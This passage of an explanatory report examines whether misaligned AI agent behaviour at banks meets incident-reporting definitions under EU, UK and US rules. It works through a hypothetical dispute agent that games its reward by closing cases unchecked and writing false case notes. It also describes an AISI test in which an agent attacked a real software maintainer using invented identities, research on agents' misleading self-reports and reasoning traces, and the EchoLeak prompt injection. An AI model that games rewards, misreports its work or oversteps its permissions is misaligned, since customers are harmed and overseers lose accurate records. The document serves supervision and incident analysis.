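# When a misaligned model behaviour counts as a reportable operational incident

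## What incident reporting is for, and what misaligned behaviour means

In financial regulation, incident reporting is the duty of a bank, insurer, broker or other supervised firm to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong in its operations. Typical cases are a payment system failing on payday or a thief copying customer records. Definitions vary by regime, but an operational incident is broadly an unplanned event that disrupts a firm's services or damages the data it holds. An incident becomes reportable when the harm or disruption exceeds the regime's threshold.

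Regulators wrote these rules with outages and breaches in mind. Financial firms now also run AI models that answer customers and assess applications. Some of these models are agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. A model can go wrong without causing an outage or a breach. It may pursue something other than what its developer or user intended, and it may leave its overseers with a false belief about what it has done. Few incident rules mention such conduct, so a firm that discovers it has to work out whether the existing rules apply.

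### Why supervisors want reports

Supervisors see little of a firm's daily operations directly. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) lists incident reporting as one of the main ways financial authorities monitor disruptions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, published FIRE as a common reporting format that authorities may choose to adopt.

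The most urgent use of a report is triage. According to *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), timely reports let the regulator understand an incident's impact, learn what the firm is doing about it and decide whether to intervene. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gives five reasons why these US federal bank regulators want notice. It lets them learn of emerging threats early, assess and act on the danger to the bank, arrange Treasury assistance, send guidance to the bank and compare incidents across banks.

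That last reason matters more than its place in the list suggests, because an incident at one bank may be the first sign of a fault in a supplier that fifty other banks use. The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, and its legislators worried that a local cyber incident at any of them could spread quickly to the whole system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the EU's reporting thresholds for financial firms, accordingly treats reports as a means of both supervision and preventing contagion. EU supervisors are also meant to pass details on to cybersecurity teams, data protection authorities and, where a crime may be involved, the police.

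Learning takes longer and needs a different kind of report. NIS2, the European Union's general cybersecurity directive, therefore requires reports in stages. A quick warning helps to limit an incident's spread and lets the firm ask for help, while a later, fuller report supplies the lessons. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, observe that financial firms' reports rarely become public, and that regulators tend to send redacted advisories to senior risk officers instead. They contrast this with aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses without fear of discipline unless they were grossly negligent. A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but was stopped or contained first. The FCA does not want near misses on its incident form, although a firm may still have to notify it of one by another route.

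### Definition, threshold, deadline, form

Under every regime, a firm first decides whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident, then whether it is serious enough to pass the reporting threshold. If it is, a deadline applies and the firm fills in a form. The FSB depicts the first two steps as nested circles. The outermost circle contains operational events, which are any observable occurrences in a firm's people, processes or systems. The next contains operational incidents, which are events that harm the firm and call for a response, and the innermost contains the incidents that the firm must report.

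If a firm decides that an event does not meet a rule's definition, it never reaches that rule's threshold, however bad the outcome was. FIRE, a shared reporting form, contains 87 items of information, 39 of them optional, but sets no common trigger or deadline. A bank that works in several countries could therefore have to report the same facts in only some of those countries.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), is the central text for finance in Europe. It requires twenty kinds of financial firm to report major incidents in their information and communication technology (ICT). NIS2 places similar duties on essential and important organisations in many sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers, but DORA applies instead where a financial firm would otherwise fall under both. In the UK, the FCA and the Prudential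 Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, start a single reporting regime on 18 March 2027.

US banks must notify their federal regulator of computer-security incidents that materially disrupt their business or are reasonably likely to. Under a separate rule, companies with shares on US markets must disclose to investors any cyber incident they judge material. They do this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. In their *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* of April 2026, the securities industry trade body SIFMA and its allies urged the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that older disclosure rules already cover material incidents.

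*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI laws, which form a separate group. The EU AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents", which it defines by a list of grave harms, so any event that meets the definition also meets the threshold for reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

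### Four ways to damage data

The EU and UK financial rules divide damage to data into four kinds: loss of availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality. The European Commission has defined each of these properties in plain terms.

Data lose availability when the firm, its clients or its counterparties cannot access or use them, even temporarily, as when a storage failure prevents a bank's customers from opening their statements. Data lose authenticity when their source cannot be trusted. A payment instruction that appears to come from a company's treasurer but was sent by a fraudster lacks authenticity, even if every figure in it is well formed.

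Data lose integrity when someone or something changes them without authorisation and leaves them inaccurate or incomplete, as when an unapproved script overwrites the repayment dates on a bank's mortgage accounts. Data lose confidentiality when an unauthorised party or system gains access to them or receives them. If a bank emails one customer's transactions to another, the data lose confidentiality even if nobody attacked the bank. The words "or system" mean that the recipient need not be a person.

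The US bank rule lists only confidentiality, integrity and availability. It omits authenticity, which could matter when a model produces a record that seems to come from someone else.

### Five explanations for one bad loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to assess loan applications and grants a loan that its own lending policy forbids. There are at least five possible explanations, and people often confuse them with one another.

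The model may simply have made an error, such as reading a salary of £48,000 as £84,000 or filling a gap in the paperwork with an employer that does not exist. Engineers call it a hallucination when a language model produces plausible but false detail of this kind. The mistake serves no objective, and the model might well get the answer right on a second run.

Statistical model drift is slower, and happens when conditions change while the model stays the same. A model fitted to borrowers when interest rates were low will go on applying the old patterns after rates rise, and its approvals will get worse month by month. The bank can usually detect this by comparing predictions with actual repayments, and can refit the model on newer data.

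An outsider may have manipulated the model into serving the outsider's own objective. For example, an applicant uploads a bank statement with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to treat the affordability check as passed, and the model follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In insider misuse, the person responsible is a member of staff. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on loan volume is authorised to use the system, but rewords a weak application until the model, working as its developer intended, approves it.

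Misaligned behaviour occurs when a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, rather than simply making an error. Suppose a bank tells an agent to process applications quickly and carefully, but scores it only on speed. The agent starts marking affordability checks as complete without running them. No outsider has tampered with the agent and no employee has asked for the shortcut, but the agent keeps taking it because it raises the score.

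This is reward gaming, in which the agent does well on a measure without doing the work the measure was supposed to track. Misaligned behaviour takes other forms too. If the agent tells a reviewer that the check came back clean, its behaviour is also deceptive, since it has created a false belief in someone who oversees it. An agent takes unsafe action if, for example, it opens a locked customer file with an administrator's password it found in a shared folder. Goal drift is a gradual move away from the objective the agent was given. For example, an agent asked to find affordable repayment plans for customers in arrears might, over many cases, come to favour whichever plan closes the case soonest. Goal drift differs from statistical drift, since an agent can drift from its goal while its predictions remain as accurate as before.

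These terms describe patterns in what a model does, and using them doesn't require a view on whether it has intentions in the human sense. The pattern can be hard to identify from a single event. If an agent falsely writes "affordability check complete", for example, that could be a hallucination or a deception. Logs showing whether the agent had access to the true answer would help to distinguish the two, as would a comparison with cases in which the falsehood gave it no advantage. The categories can also overlap, for instance when an agent follows an outsider's hidden instruction and then conceals this from its overseers.

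### Effects and causes

Whichever explanation is true, the bank has the same forbidden loan on its books. The central difficulty is that incident rules sort events by their effects on services and data, whereas "misaligned" describes why a system acted as it did. Sidhu and colleagues find the same split among researchers' schemes for classifying AI incidents. Some record why an incident occurred, and others record what harm it did. A research database can use both kinds of scheme at once, but a legal definition allows less freedom because it determines what a firm must do.

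There are good reasons for reporting rules to begin with effects. A bank can often tell within hours that customers cannot pay their rent, but may need weeks to establish the cause. A rule that applies whatever the cause also covers causes its drafters never imagined. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC mention malicious software, failures of hardware and software, staff errors "and other causes", so a misaligned agent that brought down a payment system would need no special clause. Regulators have also had to limit the number of reports. Most commenters on the US proposal thought its definitions too broad, and the agencies narrowed the final rule to incidents that cause actual, not just potential, harm. The common format, as summarised in the Bank for International Settlements' *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), likewise places root cause in the closing part of a report,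 after the assessment of impact.

Under this approach, harm can build up while every service keeps running. A bank's agent may skip affordability checks for months, giving customers faster answers while the bank accumulates borrowers who cannot repay. Monitoring for outages would not detect this. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of production incidents. There is little reason to expect monitors to do better when the model's reports about its own work are false.

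The gap also works against the purpose of reporting. Many firms build on models from the same few developers, so a tendency to fake checks could appear at dozens of banks at once. If each case were too small to pass a threshold, the supervisor would miss the kind of shared failure that reports are supposed to reveal. Sidhu and colleagues consider how to count harm that one model spreads across many deployments to be an open problem. Gupta and colleagues raise a related concern about trading. They think DORA and similar frameworks focus so narrowly on operational resilience that they neglect risks specific to AI. They tested their proposed remedy, a shared database, only on synthetic incidents, so their case rests on their reading of the rules and not on a count of real events that supervisors missed.

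California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires a report when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. But that duty falls on the developer, which builds the model (the EU AI Act calls it the provider). A bank is normally the deployer, which uses the model. If it catches its own agent in a deception, it has to start from the ordinary incident rules, and to apply them it needs to know what the agent did.

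## Establishing what the model did

Suppose a bank uses an agent, the dispute agent, to handle customers' challenges to charges. The agent is supposed to check each dispute against the transaction records and note its findings in the case file. The bank rewards it for closing disputes. On 1 April 2027, the agent starts marking disputes as resolved without checking them and writes notes in the case file describing checks it never made.

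This continues until an analyst notices at 09:00 on Monday 19 April. There is no outage or intrusion, but by then the agent has affected 14,000 of the service's 160,000 customers (8.75%), all in one country. Fixing the problem costs the bank €180,000, on top of the refunds it owes.

At 09:00 the bank knows almost none of this. The analyst can see that something is wrong with some closed cases. Someone still has to work out when the problem started, how many customers it affected and how much it cost, and to rule out an intruder. A reporting deadline may already be running.

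The flaw in the agent's reward is common. *EnvOpt* (2026), a study of the environments in which developers train agents, describes two runs of a task in which an agent had to deliver some audio clips. In both runs a tool rejected the delivery. The agent admitted the failure in one run and claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips, but both runs earned full reward because the automatic checker looked only at the final state. A bank makes the same mistake if it counts closed cases without checking how they were closed.

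### Records to secure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a malicious instruction in a web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and they are the last link in the chain before the harm.

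In Ezell and colleagues' framework, the dispute agent's reward for closing cases would be a system factor, its ability to close a case without any control stopping it would be a contextual factor, and skipping the check would be a cognitive error. They use "cognitive error" both for doing a task badly and for doing something nobody intended, so the framework doesn't separate mistakes from misaligned behaviour. It is more useful for linking each possible cause to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. The table applies the framework to the dispute agent.

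| Record | What it can establish | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Whether the bank told the agent to check every dispute | System |
| Messages and documents the agent read | Whether anyone had planted an instruction in them | Contextual |
| Tool calls and other actions | Whether the agent opened the transaction records before closing a case | All three |
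| Case files before and after | Which entries the agent changed, and what they contained earlier | Contextual |
| Permissions and credentials | What the agent could do, and through whose account | Contextual |
| Reasoning traces | Possible reasons for skipping the check | All three |
| Model version and change log | Whether the behaviour began with an update | System |
| Timestamps and session identifiers | When the behaviour began and which customers it affected | All three |

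Tool calls are the most important evidence of what the model did. If the agent wrote in a case note that it had reviewed the merchant's evidence, but the log contains no request for that evidence, the note is false, whatever the reason. This comparison works only if the surrounding software writes the log, because an agent that falsifies case notes can't be the only source for what it did.

The bank needs to establish the agent's configuration, including its permissions, from 1 to 19 April, which may differ from the one investigators find when they arrive. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC, identifies a deployed agent by its model version, policy settings, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, and by the time at which that configuration was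 in force. Any part of the configuration can change without anyone deciding to give the agent more freedom. The model risk guidance that US federal regulators issued in April 2026 will be of little help to banks here because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, it does not cover generative and agentic AI.

Some of the evidence concerns people. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of design decisions, safeguards and approval routes, which investigators can use to check whether a gap in governance contributed to an incident. If the bank's procedures required a human to approve closures, for example, investigators could use the approval log to check whether anyone had looked at the cases or simply clicked through them.

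Much of this evidence is kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stored nothing. A bank that relied on a 30-day copy would start to lose the records of 1 April on about 1 May, twelve days after the analyst's discovery. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where agents help with financial decisions or can use people's accounts. They also say that a firm's report can contain redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools, but that the firm should keep the complete logs in case investigators ask for them.

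Investigators also need the exact version because they may want to rerun the agent on the same cases, which requires the same model, settings and surrounding software. A bank that updates the agent on the afternoon of 19 April to stop the damage may make a rerun impossible, unless it first saves the old configuration and the developer still offers the old model. It could instead suspend the agent's access to the case files, which stops the harm without changing the evidence.

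### How such behaviour comes to light

The dispute agent would look successful on an ordinary dashboard because the service is up and cases are closing quickly. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns banks that the unexpected actions such an agent takes in pursuit of its assigned goal may be hard to spot in real time and can compound while it keeps working.

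Sidhu and colleagues report that people raised 38.3% of generative AI cloud incidents, a figure that comes from Microsoft's incident records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. (Sidhu and colleagues credit the study to Yan, who shares first authorship with Chen.) In other cloud services, people raised only 13.7% of incidents. The AI services' automated alarms were also less reliable, with 11.0% of them false, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. Chen and colleagues link the weaker monitoring partly to immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service.

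The 38.3% figure does not measure how often monitors miss misaligned behaviour. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% were cases of degraded performance and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, where the model runs normally but returns a bad result without an error message. Those cases involved poor-quality responses or faulty content filters, which are quite different from an agent falsifying its work. As with the dispute agent, though, nothing visibly breaks, and Chen and colleagues note that users often identify these incidents. The 38.3% figure also excludes every incident that nobody noticed. It does support giving staff and customers an easy way to report odd behaviour, and having someone read the reports.

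Chance played a part in a case from July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately left them connected to the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

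This behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI had no monitor watching the agents as they worked. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but establishing what had happened across the 122 took hours and days of automated scanning and manual reading. An agent that closes disputes through the bank's own software would not set off an alarm for unusual network traffic, so the bank could easily have taken longer than AISI to discover the problem.

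After the first discovery, a firm has to find out how many similar cases there are. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had searched around 40,000 older transcripts. Anthropic ran its own search after four separate incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during tests meant to be offline. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, because a search that missed them would be weak evidence that there were no more. The bank could test its search on the closures the analyst had spotted, then run it on every dispute since the agent went live. It would then learn that the trouble started on 1 April and not in February.

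### How far to trust the agent's own account

Someone at the bank will probably ask the agent why it closed the cases, but the answer isn't good evidence, however fluent it may be. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations and compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04, almost zero. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, so the models seem to have drawn on general knowledge of AI agents. Asking in the first person also made the answers more flattering. Blandfort tested predictions, not explanations of past conduct. Explanations might be more reliable, but a bank has no reason to assume they are.

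Agents' reports on finished work are closer to the dispute agent's case notes, and research has found that they are often misleading. In the experiments in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the unfaithful claims in such reports by type. The most common type, with 235 claims (69.3%), overstated what the agent had achieved. In some of these cases, the agent had passed only a limited check but reported that everything worked.

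Errors in an agent's account of its own work mostly overstate what it did. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These are small numbers from software tasks, but they suggest giving more weight to an agent's admission that work is unfinished than to its claim that work is complete. If the dispute agent had written "unable to check" on a case, the bank could probably believe it, but the bank would need a matching tool call before believing "checked".

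An investigator can learn more from reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts, than from a final report, but traces have problems too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine fairly small open-weight models and found that they often settled on an answer before the trace reached it, so some of the later "reasoning" was narration. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that being able to read a trace doesn't show that it reflects the model's internal computation, or that a monitor could use it to detect bad behaviour. In one of its case studies, a monitor that had the reference answer still did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

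The investigation that followed the AISI incident gives the most direct evidence that a model's answers to questions can be falsely reassuring about what it will do. During the original run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

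Järviniemi and colleagues also found that, in the runs where models went ahead with the attack, between 11% and 57% of traces, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. An innocent-looking trace therefore doesn't clear an agent. Still, the investigators could read the models' full reasoning and call it crucial to understanding the incident at all, though they concede that they had no clear way to verify it. A bank may have only a summary of the reasoning, or none. The evidence is also unlikely to improve by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

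A mention of closing cases faster in the dispute agent's trace would be a good lead, but proof that the agent skipped the checks would still have to come from the tool records.

### What a reporting decision needs to know

Reporting rules differ in wording, but the same factual questions recur: whether the agent was authorised to do what it did; whether it altered data, disrupted a service or affected anyone outside the firm; and whether an adversary was involved.

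The bank should record what the agent's credentials allowed separately from what its instructions permitted. The dispute agent's credentials let it close cases and write notes, but it had no permission to close a case it hadn't checked, or to invent the check. A lawyer deciding whether its actions were "unauthorised" will need both facts, because the agent broke its instructions while staying within its access rights.

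The agent altered data by changing the status of each case and adding false notes. Comparing copies from before and after would show exactly which entries it changed. Whether it disrupted the service is less clear. The service never went down, but for 14,000 customers it failed to do the checking it exists to do. An investigator who writes only "no outage" omits that failure, and may unintentionally settle the legal question of whether the service was disrupted.

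To measure the effect outside the firm, the bank needs to count customers as well as cases, because one customer may have several disputes. The 8.75% is a share of the customers who use the dispute service, and would be smaller as a share of all the bank's customers. The €180,000 excludes refunds, so the bank should record the two sums separately in case a threshold counts only one of them. The bank also has to decide whether this is one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem for AI incidents generally, but evidence of a common cause would help the bank decide, such as the same configuration producing the same kind of false note from the same date.

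The absence of a security alert does not rule out an adversary. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. An attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions, without breaking in or needing the user to do anything. The bank should therefore search the messages and documents that the dispute agent read for planted instructions, and check whether an employee had altered the agent's prompt or reward. If thousands of unrelated disputes have no suspicious text in common, an outside attack becomes much less likely.

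### Intent

The bank can answer all of those questions without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, which is very hard to establish. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information on EchoLeak whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. UK AISI had the transcripts of its own incident and still described a "mixed picture" of whether the agent believed it was in a fictional test. A bank that rents a model from a developer will usually have less evidence.

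Patterns in a model's errors can partly explain why it acted as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which its reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. They concluded this because all the clearly invalid justifications they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models also produced fewer such justifications, so a lack of ability didn't explain the errors. The investigators suspect that training that favours task completion was the cause, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

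The bank could check whether the dispute agent's mistakes are lopsided in the same way. A merely careless agent would sometimes leave open a dispute that it should have closed. If nearly all of the agent's mistakes end in a closure, which the bank rewards, then the reward explains them much better than chance does. That would be strong evidence of misaligned behaviour, meaning a pattern of conduct, but it would not show what, if anything, the agent believed about its notes.

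Under a rule based on effects, the bank can simply report that from 1 to 19 April the agent closed disputes without opening the transaction records and wrote notes saying it had checked them. The logs can support every part of that statement, and none of it depends on a motive. California's SB 53 is harder to satisfy this way, because the words "to subvert" in its deception clause sound like a test of purpose. Human intent can also matter if an outsider or an employee was behind the behaviour.

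The bank still needs to know why the agent acted as it did, both to fix the problem and because it will eventually have to choose a root cause on a form. If the reward caused the behaviour, an agent built on a different model may learn the same shortcut.

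## Does the behaviour meet the legal definition of an incident?

Once the bank can describe what its agent did, its lawyers have to compare that description with the legal definition of an incident. A large bank may have to check several definitions, because DORA, the UK regime, the US bank rule, the SEC's disclosure rule and data protection law all define the event differently. When a model keeps running while it misleads people or pursues the wrong goal, whether the bank has an incident can depend on seemingly small differences in wording.

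### What each definition requires

DORA's general definition of an "ICT-related incident" is in Article 3(8), in the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2022). It covers a single event or a series of linked events that meets all three of its conditions: the firm did not plan it, it "compromises the security of the network and information systems", and it has an adverse impact on either one of the four data properties or the services the firm provides. Harm to customers is therefore not enough without a compromise of security. *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)*, a summary by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has the same structure but a slightly narrower last condition, because it applies the four properties to services as well as to data. Under the regulation itself, any adverse impact on a service meets that condition.

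A second definition, in Article 3(9) of the DORA text that the Council of the European Union adopted, applies to banks, payment institutions, account information providers and electronic money institutions. It covers unplanned events that harm payment-related data or services, "whether ICT-related or not", and has no security condition.

NIS2 has the simplest of the EU definitions. Article 6(6) defines an incident as an event that compromises one of the four properties, either of data or of the services that network and information systems offer. Financial firms under DORA do not apply this definition to themselves, but it still matters to them because some of their suppliers come under NIS2 and because DORA takes its definition of "security" from the same article.

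The UK regulators began with two definitions. About two-thirds of the 61 respondents agreed with the FCA's wording, but some complained that it differed from the PRA's, and the regulators settled on a single text. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) defines an incident as an event or series of linked events that disrupts the firm's operations and, in doing so, either disrupts the delivery of a service to an end user outside the firm or affects one of the four properties of that user's data. The definition doesn't mention security. It also omits the word "unplanned", which some respondents had wanted, although the regulators exclude temporary, controlled interruptions that go to plan.

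Only the UK definition requires that a user outside the firm be affected. The FCA says these users should be identifiable and may be consumers, businesses, market participants, supervisory authorities or other members of the firm's group. If an agent falsifies a report that only the bank's own managers read, the UK definition probably doesn't cover it. It might cover false figures in a return to a supervisor.

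The US bank rule treats an event as a computer-security incident only if it does "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its contents. Harm to a service doesn't count separately. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC had proposed also counting any violation of a bank's security or acceptable-use policies as an incident, but they dropped this after commenters argued that such violations would hardly ever be serious enough to need prompt notice. So an agent doesn't cause an incident merely by breaking the bank's rules about what it may do.

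The SEC's (2023) definition for listed companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity* section, covers an "unauthorized occurrence", or a related series of them, on or through a company's information systems. The occurrence has to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems or their information. Putting data at risk is therefore enough to meet the definition, but only if the occurrence was unauthorised. None of the banking definitions includes that condition. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk* confirms that Item 1.05 of Form 8-K uses the SEC's definition.

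Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of the data or access to them. The European Commission has stated that its DORA criteria do not affect the GDPR's notification duties, so a bank has to apply this test separately.

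### Points that the texts settle

None of the definitions requires an attacker. The US agencies (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) were the most explicit about this. When two commenters asked them to leave out events with non-malicious causes, the agencies replied that the definition includes incidents "from whatever cause". Another commenter objected that a failed system upgrade was not technically a computer-security incident, and the agencies answered that this reading was too narrow.

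DORA also implies that an incident need not be malicious. Article 3(14) defines a cyber-attack as a malicious ICT-related incident, and the word "malicious" would be unnecessary if every ICT-related incident were malicious. Under NIS2, a firm's first warning must indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, which implies that some incidents involve neither. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach expressly includes accidents.

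One of the FCA's examples of an incident without an attacker resembles the case of the dispute agent. In it, an analyst uploads an incorrect payment configuration file. The end-of-day reconciliation then fails to flag mismatched transactions, so the firm issues incorrect settlement instructions, and many payments fail, arrive late or go to the wrong place. The FCA treats the configuration error, the failed control and the incorrect instructions as one series of linked events.

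That example also helps show whether the bank has one incident or thousands. Under the FCA's guidance, linked events often share a root cause, and DORA and the SEC's rule also cover a connected series of events. The dispute agent's false closures began on one date and follow one pattern, so they are a single incident under these definitions.

The banking rules are also clear about near misses. The US agencies count a near miss only to the extent that it causes actual harm, and the UK regime covers only events that have already happened. If a reviewer had caught every false note before it entered a case file, the bank would have had no incident to report under either rule. The SEC's definition is more open to argument because it uses the word "jeopardizes".

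### Is a false record a loss of integrity?

The dispute agent changed case statuses and added case notes, both of which its credentials allowed. The definitions mention data integrity but don't define it, so it is unclear whether a false entry damages integrity when it comes from an author who was allowed to edit the record.

The most useful official guidance is the EU's test for lost integrity, which is met when an unauthorised change leaves data inaccurate or incomplete. The test is part of the severity rules, in the European Union's *Article 5 Data losses* (2024), so it helps interpret Article 3(8) only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the European Commission describes some of the severity criteria as closely related to the definition.

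A security engineer might object that an agent's false note does not damage the data's integrity, because the database still holds exactly what the agent wrote. On this view, integrity means protecting data from tampering after they are entered, and a false entry is a problem of accuracy. Article 5 of the GDPR gives this view some support, because it lists accuracy separately from "integrity and confidentiality". Treating every false entry as damage to integrity might also be impractical, because a clerk's mistyped postcode would count and a large bank would have hundreds of incidents a day.

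But the EU wording makes inaccuracy part of the test for integrity, which is difficult to reconcile with the engineer's view. When an agent changes a case from "open" to "resolved", it modifies existing data, and if nobody has looked into the dispute, the new status is inaccurate. Adding a note is less obviously a modification, but it does change the case file as a whole, and a file that describes a check that never happened is inaccurate in a way that matters to the next person who relies on it. The mistyped postcode is a matter for the reporting threshold. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC accept that many banks deal every day with computer-security incidents they never need to report.

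The wider view is better for false records, though neither side can cite a text that settles the matter. It is also easier to defend in the UK and under the US bank rule, because those definitions refer only to an effect on integrity or harm to it and do not depend on whether anyone authorised the change.

The argument from authenticity is weaker. Read literally, the European Union test of whether the data's source can still be trusted fits the dispute agent quite well, because once the bank knows that the agent invents checks, it can't trust anything else the agent has written. But the same could be true of any unreliable source. Authenticity is ordinarily lost when data appear to come from someone who didn't send them, and the dispute agent did write its own notes. The argument would be much stronger if an agent signed its notes with an employee's name, or attributed a statement to a merchant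 who had never made one.

### Can a bank's own agent act without authorisation?

Authorisation matters to the EU's account of integrity, the SEC's definition and the parts of the GDPR's definition on access and disclosure. The bank's lawyers could argue that nothing its own agent does is unauthorised, because the bank chose the agent, gave it credentials and connected it to the case files, and the software accepted every entry. They could say that the agent, unlike an employee, is a tool with no authority of its own to exceed, so its actions are the bank's actions. They could add that nobody authorises software bugs, so if departing from instructions were enough, every bug would be an unauthorised occurrence.

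The wording of the legal texts counts against this argument. The European Union test for confidentiality refers to disclosure to an "unauthorised party or system", so its drafters accepted that a system can lack authorisation. In the SEC's definition, "unauthorised" describes the occurrence rather than the actor, so the company has to consider whether it authorised what happened, regardless of the agent's legal status.

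DORA also connects access with purpose. Article 9(4), in the Council of the European Union text, requires firms to limit access to what they need for "legitimate and approved functions and activities only". Banks already think this way about their staff. If an employee used a valid login to look up a neighbour's balance, few banks would call the search authorised. The European Commission describes the most serious kind of system access as both "malicious" and "unauthorised", which suggests that access can be unauthorised without being malicious.

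The answer probably depends on how far the agent exceeded its permissions. An agent that opens a locked file with an administrator's password from a shared folder lacks authorisation in every sense, since nobody gave it the credential or approved its use. At the other extreme, an arrears agent that drifts towards quick repayment plans is still doing what the bank permits, only less well, so its behaviour isn't unauthorised.

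The dispute agent falls between the two, because it used its own credentials to do something the bank had not permitted. Whether its unchecked closures count as unauthorised depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. If the system prompt told it to check every dispute before closing it, they were unauthorised. If the prompt only told it to resolve disputes efficiently, the case for calling them unauthorised is much weaker. This gives banks a perverse incentive to write vague instructions, since they will then have fewer unauthorised events to disclose.

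### Security in a system that works as built

DORA's requirement that the event compromise security is the hardest condition for misaligned behaviour to meet. In the dispute agent's case, the bank's security was fine in the everyday sense of the word. No intruder got in, the database stayed up, the agent's software worked, and the agent did what it had been rewarded for doing.

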